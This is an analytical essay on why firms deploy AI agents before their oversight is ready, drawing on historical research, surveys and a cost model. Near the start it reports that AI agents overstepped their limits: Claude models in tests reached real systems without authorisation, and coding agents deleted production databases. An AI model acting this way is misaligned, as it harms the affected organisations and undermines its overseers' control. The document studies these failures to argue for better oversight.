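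Anthropic judged that its cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This limit is strict but crude, because it rules out any test that needs the live internet. Anthropic may not have had a narrower limit it trusted.

More serious cases came from cybersecurity evaluations, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four of them. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's released products, which is standard in such tests.

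A trial differs from deployment only if the isolation works. When it fails, as it did here, an agent can reach live systems with fewer protections than a customer's agent would have. Still, these cases are weak evidence about how a shop or an insurer introduces agents, because AI developers run unreleased models in enormous numbers, often to test whether they can do something dangerous. But the developers took weeks or months to notice the incidents, even though they keep detailed transcripts and employ specialists in agent behaviour. A company with fewer records and no such specialists could easily take longer.

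### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In PocketOS's case, an agent made a mistake, but an attacker can also take control of a firm's AI tool. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation found that the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool, according to a November 2026 Futurism report.

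The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the AI tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element in the attack, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, better oversight of the tool might have removed one step from a largely conventional attack, and the attackers might have found another way in.

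The timing of oversight is also less clear for the theft than for the deletions. Showing that oversight came late would require knowing when Binance deployed the tool, what the tool could access, and whether anyone was monitoring it while the attackers prepared.

### Why the number of known cases means little

Replit, Railway and Amazon each gave an agent access to live systems and added a particular control only after a failure. These incidents show that firms don't always build their oversight first, but collecting more such cases wouldn't reveal what share of firms deploy first.

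If Crane's token had allowed only changes to web domains, the agent would have tried to delete the volume and received an error message. Crane might never have noticed, and no newspaper would have reported it. Incidents that controls prevent are rarely reported, so a collection of incidents will consist mostly of cases where controls were missing or failed, even if most firms had good ones.

The public could hear of about the same number of AI agent failures whether most firms or few firms built their oversight before deployment. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 firms with agents, a serious failure happens each year at 1% of the firms that had their controls ready at launch and at 5% of the others. If 90% of firms were ready, there are 90 failures among the ready firms and 50 among the others, or 140 in total. If only 10% were ready, there are 10 and 450, or 460 in total. If one failure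 in 10 becomes public in the first case and one in 33 in the second, the public hears of about 14 failures in both.

In the first situation, 64% of the failures happen at firms that were ready, compared with 2% in the second. The mix of known cases may not reveal that difference, because known failures aren't a random sample. Journalists are probably more interested in a company that left its database unprotected than in one whose careful precautions fell just short. And after almost any failure, investigators can find some control that would have prevented it, so even a well-prepared firm may look careless in hindsight.

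Many failures never become public. The failures at SaaStr and PocketOS did because their founders posted about them on X. AWS wrote an internal report on the December interruption but never published it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Firms sometimes don't know about their own failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, after discovering that the search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Few companies could afford a search on that scale, and many don't keep the records it would require.

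Publicity can also exaggerate the role of AI. If a human engineer had deleted PocketOS's database, the story probably wouldn't have spread beyond the car rental business. Public databases then repeat errors from early reports. In OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated says that the agent deleted all the backups, although Railway had offsite copies. Surveys that count incidents don't depend on the press, but their definitions of an incident vary widely.

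A firm that adds a control after a failure may have been planning it already. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions, and the company might have extended the delay to its API that summer even without the incident. Only Railway's internal records from before the failure could show whether it had planned to.

Most of the fixes are known only from the companies' own announcements, made while customers or journalists were watching. An outsider can't easily check whether Amazon's reviewers read the changes they approve. Railway's fix is much easier to check, because a customer can delete an empty test volume through the API and see whether it can still be restored the next day.

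## Did processes and controls trail earlier technologies?

Historians and management researchers have spent decades studying how quickly the rest of the organisation changed after companies adopted electric motors and computers. Dated records on AI agents could contradict several of their claims, but their research can't show when firms today build controls for agents.

| Claim about earlier technologies | What would count against it for AI agents |
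|---|---|
| Organisations adopt new technology faster than new ways of managing | Most firms have owners, rules and shutdown rehearsals in place before launch |
| A technology pays off fully only if the firm also reorganises its work | Firms that keep their old procedures gain as much from agents as firms that change them |
| Organisations adapt in a short burst after introduction and then mostly stop | Firms keep adding controls at a steady pace for years, without a failure to prompt them |
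| Use keeps growing long after purchase | Firms give agents their full workload as soon as they buy them |
| New technology can displace existing supervision | Staff continue the checks they made before the agent arrived |

### Organisational lag in public libraries

In the 1960s, William Evan of MIT proposed that organisations change their technology faster than their management. In *Commentary*, Evan (1965) distinguished technical innovations, such as a new product or process, from administrative ones, such as a new policy on hiring, budgets, tasks or authority. He suspected that managers reject administrative proposals more often because these seem less tangible and further from the organisation's main goal, and because their benefits are less certain and slower to appear. He called the resulting delay organisational lag, and expected it to slow technical innovation too in the long run.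 He developed the idea in a 1966 article.

Damanpour (1983), in *Technical Versus Administrative Rates of Organizational Innovation*, tested the hypothesis on public libraries. He sent a questionnaire to 158 libraries in six northeastern US states, and 85 returned usable answers about the innovations they had introduced between 1970 and 1982. On average, they introduced more technical than administrative innovations. Administrative innovation lagged further behind in larger libraries and in those that performed poorly.

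In a 1984 analysis of the 85 libraries, Damanpour and Evan found that technical and administrative innovation went together more closely in the high-performing ones. Griffith, in *Top Management Research*, quotes their conclusion that a balanced rate of adoption does more for performance than either kind alone. However, well-run libraries may simply have had the time and money for both, and Damanpour found no significant effect of innovation on a measure of efficiency.

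Organisations can adopt technical innovations at a higher rate than administrative ones and still make the administrative changes first. A library that introduced six technical and four administrative innovations in twelve years would have a higher technical rate even if all four administrative changes came first. The libraries Damanpour and Evan studied may have followed a similar order, since they found that administrative innovations triggered technical ones more readily than the reverse. Damanpour, Szabat and Evan (1989), in *The Relationship Between Types of Innovation and Organizational Performance*, then analysed the same 85 libraries over consecutive periods and found that administrative changes led to technical changes. The main evidence for organisational lag therefore also suggests that changes in management can prepare organisations for new technology.

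The library data also don't match each technology with the controls it needs. A new staff rota counts as an administrative innovation, but it doesn't make a new lending system safer. Oversight lag is how far an agent's own controls trail its deployment, so the library data are only indirect evidence about it.

Evan's reasons seem to apply to oversight. A monitor that watches for odd refunds doesn't increase sales, and its main benefit, preventing fraud, is hard to see. But some controls are technical, such as a payment limit set in software, while others are administrative, such as naming an owner for each agent. If Evan was right, firms should be slowest to name owners, rehearse shutdowns and retire old agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's survey fits this prediction, since far more respondents reviewed permissions than had a formal process for decommissioning agents. But the survey fits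 equally well with a simpler explanation, that no agent can start work without credentials.

### Electric motors on old shafts

The economic historian Paul David argued in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer", that computers might be slow to raise productivity for the same reasons electricity had been. According to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, an essay about his work, David reported that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories around 1900, some two decades after the light bulb was invented. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

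In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Each machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. When manufacturers bought electric motors, they often kept much of this arrangement and used "group drive", in which one motor turned a section of shafting for several machines.

The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then build single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the rest. Devine (1983) also concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the greater output from the same capital and labour. David and Wright report that manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919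 and 1929.

A firm can make a similar partial change by connecting an agent to a procedure designed for people. Amazon reportedly did this when it gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. Those permissions suited an engineer who would probably hesitate before deleting an environment.

But slow reorganisation was only one cause of the delay in electrification. Many steam- and water-powered plants still worked well, and David and Wright argue that replacing them would have been unprofitable. Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914–1917. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages relative to other prices were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave manufacturers more reason to save labour.

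Records from individual factories show similar obstacles. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) studied factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills. The share of textile producers using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and factories that electrified increased their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Water-powered factories were slower to switch than steam-powered ones, which Damron attributes to the money they had already sunk into their equipment. Corporations electrified more often than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydropower plant also helped, but only within about 30 kilometres.

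The decades that electrification took are a poor guide to how long firms will take to build oversight for agents, because a company can connect an agent in an afternoon without rebuilding anything or waiting for a power line. The delay also differed in kind, since many factory owners were slow to adopt electricity at all, whereas the concern about agents is that firms adopt them quickly and leave the controls for later.

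### Computers and reorganised work

Economists call two investments complements if having one makes the other more valuable. Suppose the refund shop's agent saves €2,000 a month under the old procedures. A better procedure for sorting refund requests would save €500 without the agent, and the two together would save €4,000. The agent is then worth €3,500 a month to a shop with the new procedure, but only €2,000 to a shop without it. In general, if V is the value to the firm, technology T and reorganisation R are complements when

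V(T and R) − V(R) > V(T) − V(neither).

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, found evidence in data on individual firms that information technology, reorganised workplaces, and new products and services were complements. The evidence came from both firms' investments and their productivity. They also found that firms that adopted these innovations tended to use more skilled workers, and that computers changed the demand for labour more when firms combined them with organisational investments.

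The study did not establish that computers pay off only with reorganised work, although people often cite it as evidence for that claim. A later study, *Organizational Redesign Information Technologies and Workplace Productivity*, describes it as mainly about the demand for skilled labour and only "more peripherally" about productivity. A technology that complements reorganised work can also be useful without it. In the example, the refund agent still saves €2,000 a month under the old procedures. Current Census data on AI show a similar association between operational investment and commercial results, but an association can also arise because successful firms have more money to invest.

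The theory of complements doesn't predict which investment comes first. A shop that knew all three figures would want the agent and the new procedure at the same time. It might still start with the agent, because a vendor can deliver one this week, while the shop has to work out the procedure itself.

Controls complement agents in a similar way, since a payment limit is worth much more to a shop whose agent can make payments. But under the theory, the shop has a reason to add the limit only to the extent that it would bear the losses the limit prevents.

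### A few months to adapt

In *Windows of Opportunity*, Tyre and Orlikowski (1994) studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted to new process technology. They found that users explored and modified the technology for a fairly brief period after its introduction. Then routines took over, and the technology and the habits around it began to "congeal", often with problems still unresolved. Later changes came in episodes, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. In *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, they write that effort declines dramatically after the first few months, as users turn their attention to regular production.

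Suppose the refund shop launches its agent on 1 March and plans to add the €200 approval limit "once things settle down". In March, everyone is watching the agent, and the developers change it almost every day. By June, customer service has moved two people to other work, and the website promises same-day refunds. The limit is still as easy to program, but now someone has to approve the larger refunds, and the shop may have to withdraw its promise. More people have a reason to object, so the shop may not add the limit until it loses money.

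Something similar seems to have happened at Railway, where engineers' scripts had relied for years on immediate deletion through the API. The company changed how API deletion worked only after an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

If Tyre and Orlikowski's pattern holds for oversight, an average lag could be very misleading. Suppose half of firms finish their controls two months after launch, while attention is still high, and the other half finish three years after launch, following an incident. The average lag is 19 months, but no firm's lag was close to that. A firm that has postponed a control for six months would have little reason to expect to finish it in the seventh.

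The same research also gives firms a reason to leave some oversight work until after launch. Users find unexpected problems only once they start working with a technology, and the shop can't know beforehand which clauses of its returns policy the agent will misread. The shop could set hard limits before launch, adjust its monitor during the first few weeks, and schedule a review for the third month, when attention would normally be fading. Vendors update agents far more often than factories replace their machines, so a firm could treat each major update as a new introduction, though none of these studies tested that idea.

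Three organisations are too few to establish a general rule, and Orlikowski's later work is evidence against one. According to AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, she found that people at another firm kept adapting their work in ways nobody had anticipated, and she thought this was likely to happen elsewhere. A firm like that still has a reasonable chance of introducing a control after the first few months without a disaster happening first.

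### Buying a technology and using it

A firm may also buy a technology long before using it. In 1999, Fichman and Kemerer defined the "assimilation gap" as the difference between the cumulative acquisitions and cumulative deployments of an innovation across a population of possible adopters. If 100 firms have bought some software and 60 have deployed it, the gap is 40 firms. Their definition, as Swanson quotes it, could in principle apply to any two events in the assimilation process.

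Researchers could therefore use the same method for agents and their oversight. The gap at time t is D(t) − O(t), where D(t) is the number of firms that have deployed an agent by then and O(t) is the number with working oversight by then. A survey can measure this gap on one day, and adding up the gap over time gives the total delay. Suppose ten firms deploy agents on 1 January, and five of them have working oversight from 1 April and the other five from 1 July. The gap is ten firms for three months and five firms for another three, so the total delay is 45 firm-months, an average lag of 4.5 months per firm.

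This calculation works only once every firm has finished building its oversight, and it can hide firms that were late. If one firm finished six months before launch and another finished six months after, the average lag would be zero, even though the second firm ran an agent without proper oversight for half a year. Researchers would still need dates for each firm.

They would also need to measure from deployment rather than purchase. Suppose the refund shop buys an agent in January, tests its controls in April and launches in June. Measured from the purchase, the oversight was three months late, but it was ready two months before the agent handled a real order. Surveys that count a signed contract as adoption can therefore make firms look less prepared than they are.

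Use also keeps growing after a firm has started. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the amount of text the product generated for customers grew about sevenfold. Among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total increase.

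All five researchers worked for OpenAI as staff or paid contractors, and nearly all the output came from chat rather than agents. Still, the figures illustrate how a firm's AI output can exceed its capacity for oversight even if the firm buys nothing new. A supervisor who can properly check 50 refunds a day will struggle with 200, even though the agent, its permissions and the approval rule have not changed.

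### AI in American factories

The most relevant of these studies is about AI itself. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses data collected with the Census Bureau on AI use in manufacturing in 2017 and 2021. It finds a "J-curve", in which a firm's performance falls after it adopts AI and later rises.

The study uses two datasets, one covering about 28,500 plants in 2021 and the other following about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The AI it examines includes machine vision, software that predicts when equipment will fail, and robots that use AI. The data predate ChatGPT's release, so the study doesn't cover agents built on language models.

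*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021. Plants with more structured management of production were more likely to use it, but a plant's earlier productivity did not predict use. The link between management and AI use resembles the library finding that administrative changes lead to technical ones, although a single survey can't show which came first.

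Plants that used more AI had higher total output, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for plant size and industry. After they also accounted for differences in management, equipment and other characteristics, plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher (roughly a typical plant's distance from the average) had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. This measures output relative to labour, capital and other inputs. When the researchers followed firms from 2012 to 2017, they found a loss of about 2% for the same difference in AI use.

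Such losses can occur even if the AI eventually works well. For example, an algorithm learning the best settings for a production line has to try some worse ones, which reduces output. In the study, plants using AI also bought more industrial robots and held more half-finished goods, which can serve as a buffer while a process is unreliable.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 had grown faster by 2021. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 0.8 percentage points more growth in employment, 0.5 in revenue and 0.3 in labour productivity. Employment across the sector fell by 1.5% over that period.

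These figures include only firms that survived until 2021, so they exclude any that failed because of AI. The 0.3-point gain in productivity is also much smaller than the earlier 2% loss. The two measures of productivity differ, but the average early adopter may still have been behind in 2021. McElheran and colleagues don't know exactly when each firm adopted AI and could not identify when the gains exceeded the losses.

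### Where the 44% loss comes from

McElheran and colleagues also estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use lowers productivity by about 44%. This figure comes from a different method and applies to only a small group of plants.

A simple comparison can make AI look better than it is, because well-run plants may be more likely to adopt it. The researchers couldn't assign AI to plants at random, so they used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a plant's productivity only by changing how much AI it uses. Their variable was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise when asked about barriers to AI, and they compared plants whose managers did with plants whose managers did not.

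Plants that didn't report this barrier used 0.083 standard deviations more AI, and their labour productivity was 0.064 lower on a logarithmic scale. If AI caused the whole difference in productivity, dividing one number by the other gives the effect of a full standard deviation:

−0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77.

The estimate for total factor productivity, which also accounts for capital, is −0.587 on a logarithmic scale, or a loss of about 44% (e^(−0.587) − 1).

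The method measures the effect only at plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise. It excludes plants that would have hired experts to get AI and plants that would not have used AI even with experts on staff. The remaining plants, the marginal adopters, made up about 3% of the sample. They were more likely than average to belong to a company with several plants, but 60% less likely to be highly digitalised. They probably had good reasons to try AI but poor data to run it on. Their losses are weak evidence about a typical factory and even weaker evidence about an online shop with a refund agent.

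The estimate is uncertain even for the marginal adopters, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%. An earlier version of the paper estimated the loss at around 60 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

It also depends on the assumption that AI expertise affects productivity only through AI. That would be wrong if, for example, plants had hired AI experts instead of good production engineers. The researchers looked at two groups in which expertise did not predict AI use: plants that make varied products to order and firms with a single plant. If expertise affected productivity in some other way, a difference in productivity should have appeared there too. They found no clear difference, but both results are too imprecise to rule out one as large as in the full sample. The existence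 of an early loss is more credible than its estimated size, because the researchers found a loss with all three methods.

### Supervision that AI displaced

The losses were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. McElheran and colleagues found that these plants gave up some of their structured management practices when they adopted AI. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use lowered their score on these practices by 0.83 standard deviations. The decline was greatest in practices that involved non-managers, who became less likely to review performance figures or know the production targets.

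These practices are a form of supervision. McElheran and colleagues describe an earlier study of a car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. A worker who knows the target and sees the daily figures can notice a problem before a manager does. A plant that replaces this worker with an automated system, or stops showing staff the figures, loses those warnings.

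The researchers estimate that abandoning these practices explains about half of the 68% productivity loss at older plants. They took the value of good management from an earlier experiment in Indian factories and calculated that the decline in practices alone would lower productivity by 32%. A second calculation, using an estimate from American plants, gave 29%.

However, percentage losses compound. A plant that loses 32% of its output produces 68 units out of every 100, and it has to lose 53% of those to fall to 32. On a logarithmic scale, where losses can be added, the abandoned practices account for 0.40 of the 1.13 total in the larger estimate, or about 35%. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* also put their share at roughly one-third. The newer estimate depends on the same uncertain instrumental variable as the 44% loss.

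For AI agents, the finding means that oversight can disappear as well as arrive late. Before the refund shop had an agent, three employees handled refunds at neighbouring desks. If one of them had noticed several claims for cracked blenders from new accounts, she would probably have mentioned it to the others. When the agent took over refunds, the employees moved to other work. Nobody decided to stop looking for fraud, because it had never been anyone's official task. With its new payment limit and log, the shop may even report more controls than before while being less likely to notice the fraud.

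To detect this loss, researchers would need to record which checks staff made before deployment, including informal ones, and whether anyone still makes them six months later. Comparing the dates of deployment and of new controls would not reveal it alone. A firm could record these checks before launch by asking the staff who do the work what they look out for.

### How far the comparison holds

Most of this research is about productivity. A factory owner who put electric motors on old shafts lost potential output, and could see a competitor with a better layout producing more. Missing oversight, however, may have no visible effect for years. Suppose a shop with an unmonitored refund agent has a 2% chance of a serious data leak each year. About 90% of such shops (0.98⁵) would go five years without one, and their owners could reasonably believe they had saved money by doing without a monitor.

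When an agent fails, much of the harm may fall on people outside the firm. The refund shop's customers would have their addresses exposed, and PocketOS's failure left car rental companies with no record of the people collecting their cars. When a firm's own output falls, it has a strong reason to reorganise, which is presumably part of why performance recovers in the J-curve. It has less reason to fix a problem that mainly hurts others. A firm could therefore become more productive from the first day it uses an agent and still leave its oversight unfinished for years.

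In other ways, oversight should be easier to build than the changes that earlier technologies required, such as rebuilding factories. Replit began separating its customers' live databases within days of the deletion, and Railway extended its 48-hour delay within about a week. Firms can also adapt security procedures they already have, and many of the developers in *Measuring Agents in Production* had restricted what their agents could do in the original design. Studies of security spending that measure breaches instead of output are probably a closer comparison than studies of cotton mills.

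## Why would a firm deploy first?

A firm may deploy an agent before its oversight works because deploying looks more profitable than waiting. A simple model with invented numbers shows when deploying first would in fact be more profitable.

Suppose a company has an agent ready to use but needs T months to build and test the controls for it. Each month of use is worth b to the company. While the agent runs without oversight, there is a probability p each month of a serious incident, which costs the company L. Adding the controls later costs R more than building them before launch, because engineers then have to change a system that people already rely on. Compared with waiting, deploying now gains the company

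T(b − pL) − R.

Suppose T is 6 months, b is $100,000, p is 2%, L is $2 million and R is $150,000. Incidents cost the company an average of $40,000 a month (2% of $2 million). That leaves $60,000 of the monthly benefit, or $360,000 over six months. After paying the extra $150,000 for late controls, the company gains $210,000.

Suppose each incident also costs customers and other outsiders $4 million. That adds $80,000 a month in expected harm, so the overall result is 6 × ($100,000 − $120,000) − $150,000, a loss of $270,000. The company still expects to gain $210,000 because it doesn't pay for the harm to outsiders.

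A manager who deploys first will also usually look right afterwards. The chance of six months without an incident is 0.98⁶, or about 89%, and the company then comes out $450,000 ahead. With a single incident, it loses $1.55 million instead. A small company that couldn't survive that loss should wait, even though deploying first is profitable on average.

### What would make the company wait

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

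| Assumption | Value in the example | The company does better by waiting if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly benefit (b) | $100,000 | Below $65,000 |
| Monthly chance of an incident (p) | 2% | Above 3.75% |
| Cost of an incident to the company (L) | $2 million | Above $3.75 million |
| Extra cost of late controls (R) | $150,000 | Above $360,000 |
| Months of waiting (T) | 6 | Below 2.5 |

The decision to deploy first is most sensitive to the expected benefit. A 35% fall in the benefit would reverse it, whereas the chance or cost of an incident would have to rise by almost 90%. Some companies probably overestimate the benefit. Cybersecurity Dive describes an EY survey of 500 security leaders at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. About half of those using AI for cybersecurity said agentic tools had returned less than $1 million, and another 12% had seen no return or hadn't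 tracked it. If the return came over a year, $1 million would be about $83,000 a month. In July 2026, EY also reported that most senior leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs, the charges for the text a model processes.

The chance of an incident may be close to the point where waiting becomes better than deploying first. In EY's September survey, 36% of respondents had had an AI incident with material negative effects. That implies a monthly chance of about 3.7% if all the incidents happened within one year, or about 1.8% if they were spread over two. These companies had some oversight, so the chance without any would presumably be higher. But the figure covers all AI, and an agent that sorts IT tickets is less dangerous than one that makes payments.

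### Competition

Business leaders told Grant Thornton that competitors' moves were the biggest external pressure on them to adopt AI. Such pressure can make every company deploy first even when all of them would do better by waiting.

In the example, suppose $55,000 of the monthly benefit comes from lower costs and the other $45,000 from customers the company wins from slower rivals or would otherwise lose to faster ones. Deploying is then worth $100,000 a month to any single company, whatever the others do. But if all of them deploy, nobody gains customers and each company gets only the $55,000. Each ends up $60,000 worse off than if all had waited (6 × ($55,000 − $40,000) − $150,000 = −$60,000). A company that waited alone would do even worse, because it would lose customers.

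A poll that EY published in March 2026 seems to show a strong preference for speed. Of the technology executives polled, 85% said their organisation prioritises speed to market and manages regulatory and ethical risks as the technology evolves in real use, and 78% said AI adoption was outpacing their ability to manage its risks. Atomik Research conducted the poll online in January and February among 500 US business leaders in the technology industry, all at organisations with at least 5,000 employees.

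The 85% chose speed partly because the alternative was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", which few companies could honestly claim. Even GovTech, which released its coding agents in stages with a first set of controls already in place, might have had to choose speed. EY also defined autonomous AI in its poll as systems that can perform any intellectual task at or above human level, so some respondents may have been thinking of something much more powerful than a refund agent.

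Other surveys found a much more even split. In a survey of 548 US executives for Zapier, which sells workflow automation, 41% said their company moves fast and refines governance along the way, while 47% said it holds off until governance and testing are fully in place (Kutch, 2026, *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies*). In a survey by OneTrust, which sells AI governance software, 40% of respondents said their organisations encourage the use of agents while controls are still developing, and 47% said they encourage it with defined controls in place (Pogorelec, 2026, *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved*).

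In both surveys, about four in ten respondents described deploying before governance was finished. This is more direct evidence of which came first than answers about "mature" governance, but respondents were describing a general approach, and the results contain no dates.

Executives may also feel the pressure more than their staff do. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), which surveyed 193 compliance, risk and audit leaders, reports that executives were driving adoption too fast for compliance teams to keep up.

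There is also evidence against this explanation. According to the headline of a December 2026 EY survey, top executives put trust and data control above deployment speed. This is nearly the opposite of the March result, but that poll covered only large technology companies, so executives haven't necessarily changed their minds.

### Costs that fall on others

Companies pay for some of the damage their AI does. Nearly all organisations in an October 2025 EY survey reported financial losses from AI risks, and 47% of respondents to a Zapier survey said problems with AI workflows had increased manual work or operating costs.

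Customers also bear some of the harm from errors. In Zapier's survey, 41% of executives reported errors that reached customers or clients, but only 26% reported an effect on revenue. So at least 15% reported errors that reached customers but no effect on revenue. Many of these errors were probably trivial, such as a misspelled name. Others might take a customer an afternoon on the phone to fix, and that time never appears in the company's accounts.

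In the model, the company would wait if it had to pay about 44% of the outsiders' $4 million, because its own cost per incident would then reach $3.75 million. Contracts, lawsuits and legal duties can all shift costs this way.

The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that it explains what firms do. Executives would rarely admit in a survey that they had ignored harm to customers, and many may never have estimated that harm. A company that deploys first because it underestimates the chance of an incident behaves just as one that knows the risk and expects others to bear the harm.

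### Reviews that take too long

The longer a review takes, the more a company gains by skipping it. In the example, if the controls took only two months to build, deploying first would lose money, because the company would gain $120,000 in net benefit but pay an extra $150,000 to add the controls late.

OneTrust's *2026 AI-Ready Governance Report* found that 96% of respondents had seen governance requirements slow or complicate at least one AI initiative in the previous year. OneTrust and Sapio Research surveyed 1,200 senior decision-makers in eight markets in June and July 2026, all at organisations with at least $100 million in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026). Pogorelec notes that governance slowed, paused or complicated agentic workflows more often than any other type of initiative.

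One complicated project in a year is enough to be counted in the 96%. The figure also doesn't mean that the requirements were excessive, because a review that never delays anything probably isn't finding many problems.

Delays are also evidence that many companies check before launch. Lagonsin (2026), in *Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews*, reports that security or compliance reviews delayed AI projects before production at 82.9% of organisations surveyed. The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Protegrity, a data security company. A firm that reviews some projects can still launch others without review.

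Reviews may be slow partly because people do them by hand. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, based on a survey of 200 technical leaders and practitioners, argues that manual reviews and central approval boards can't keep up with how companies use AI. If a review starts late in a project, the team may already have promised a launch date, so even a reasonable objection causes a delay. Companies also lack people to do the work. In the EY survey described by Cybersecurity Dive, 90% of security leaders had trouble recruiting and keeping staff who could manage AI products.

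A slow review can leave a company with less oversight than a faster one. A third of OneTrust's respondents had seen employees use unapproved AI because approved tools or processes weren't available quickly enough. Suppose all of a company's projects are equally risky. A strict review that removes 80% of the risk from each project it covers, but covers only half of them, removes 40% of the total risk. A faster review that removes 60% of the risk from each project, but covers 90% of them, removes 54%.

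OneTrust, Protegrity and Zapier all sell products that they say provide faster or automatic controls, so each benefits if customers believe manual review is the problem. None of these surveys compared companies before and after they made reviews faster.

### Departments and employees who don't ask

In the model, the firm makes a single decision. But an employee with a company card can connect an agent to the firm's systems even if no one in charge has compared deploying with waiting.

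In October 2026, local American news sites reported that 79% of executives say employees work around AI governance policies. KESQ's version, *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), came from the content distributor Stacker and reprints Kutch's August article for Zapier. The survey firm Centiment collected the answers between 7 and 11 May, about five months before the news reports.

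The 79% combines the 52% of executives who said employees widely bypass governance to deploy or change AI workflows faster and the 27% who said this happens only in particular teams. Speed may therefore be one reason to deploy first. The survey covered only companies that use AI in core business workflows. Since 47% of the same executives said their company waits for governance before deploying, at least 26% must have reported both the waiting and the bypassing. A company can therefore have a sincere policy of building oversight first and still have agents that started without it.

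Reports of workarounds fell from about 81% at companies with fewer than 5,000 employees to 64% at larger ones. Kutch suggests that executives at very large companies see less of what happens. Larger companies may also enforce their rules better, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

In EY's March poll, executives reported that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight, yet 70% of the executives said their organisation managed AI approvals and guardrails centrally. Central approval evidently doesn't reach many departments, although the 52% is partly guesswork because executives had to estimate the share of projects nobody approved. It also covers AI initiatives of every kind, including many that could reasonably go without formal approval.

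Employees give similar accounts of themselves. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, while 90% of executives were confident they could see which AI tools their organisation used. In a survey of professionals by LexisNexis, which sells legal and business information, 53% said they used generative AI without formal approval. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools.

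Most of this unauthorised use probably involves chatbots, which can leak a contract pasted into them but can't pay an invoice. In EY's March poll, 45% of the executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorised tools. These surveys support the claim that employees adopt AI without asking, but they are only weak evidence that employees deploy agents with access to payments or customer records without asking.

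Employees have their own reasons to use AI before oversight is in place. Someone who finishes a report two hours early keeps much of the benefit, while the company bears most of the harm from a leak. In the LexisNexis survey, 55% of respondents paid for their own AI tools, and most of them used the tools for work, so they must see a benefit. Not all of them are breaking a rule. In the same survey, 28% said their organisation had no policy on generative AI, and 42% weren't sure whether it had one.

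### Nobody in a position to refuse

One department can gain from an agent while another part of the company pays for its controls and failures. Suppose the refund agent is worth only $50,000 a month. Under the model, the company would lose $90,000 by deploying it six months early. But if the benefit goes to customer service and the costs come out of the IT and legal budgets, customer service gains $300,000. Its manager will want to launch and can cite that gain in support.

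Somebody outside the department therefore has to be able to block an agent. In EY's March poll, half of the executives said their AI governance or ethics leaders could independently halt a high-priority or revenue-generating project that failed safety and ethical guardrails. Another 42% said halting one required the board or chief executive. That can work when the chief executive has time to listen, but a governance leader probably won't take every doubtful agent to the board.

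When boards approve money for an AI project, they could also name someone with the power to halt the project. The Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit* covers a Grant Thornton survey in which three-quarters of boards had approved major AI investments.

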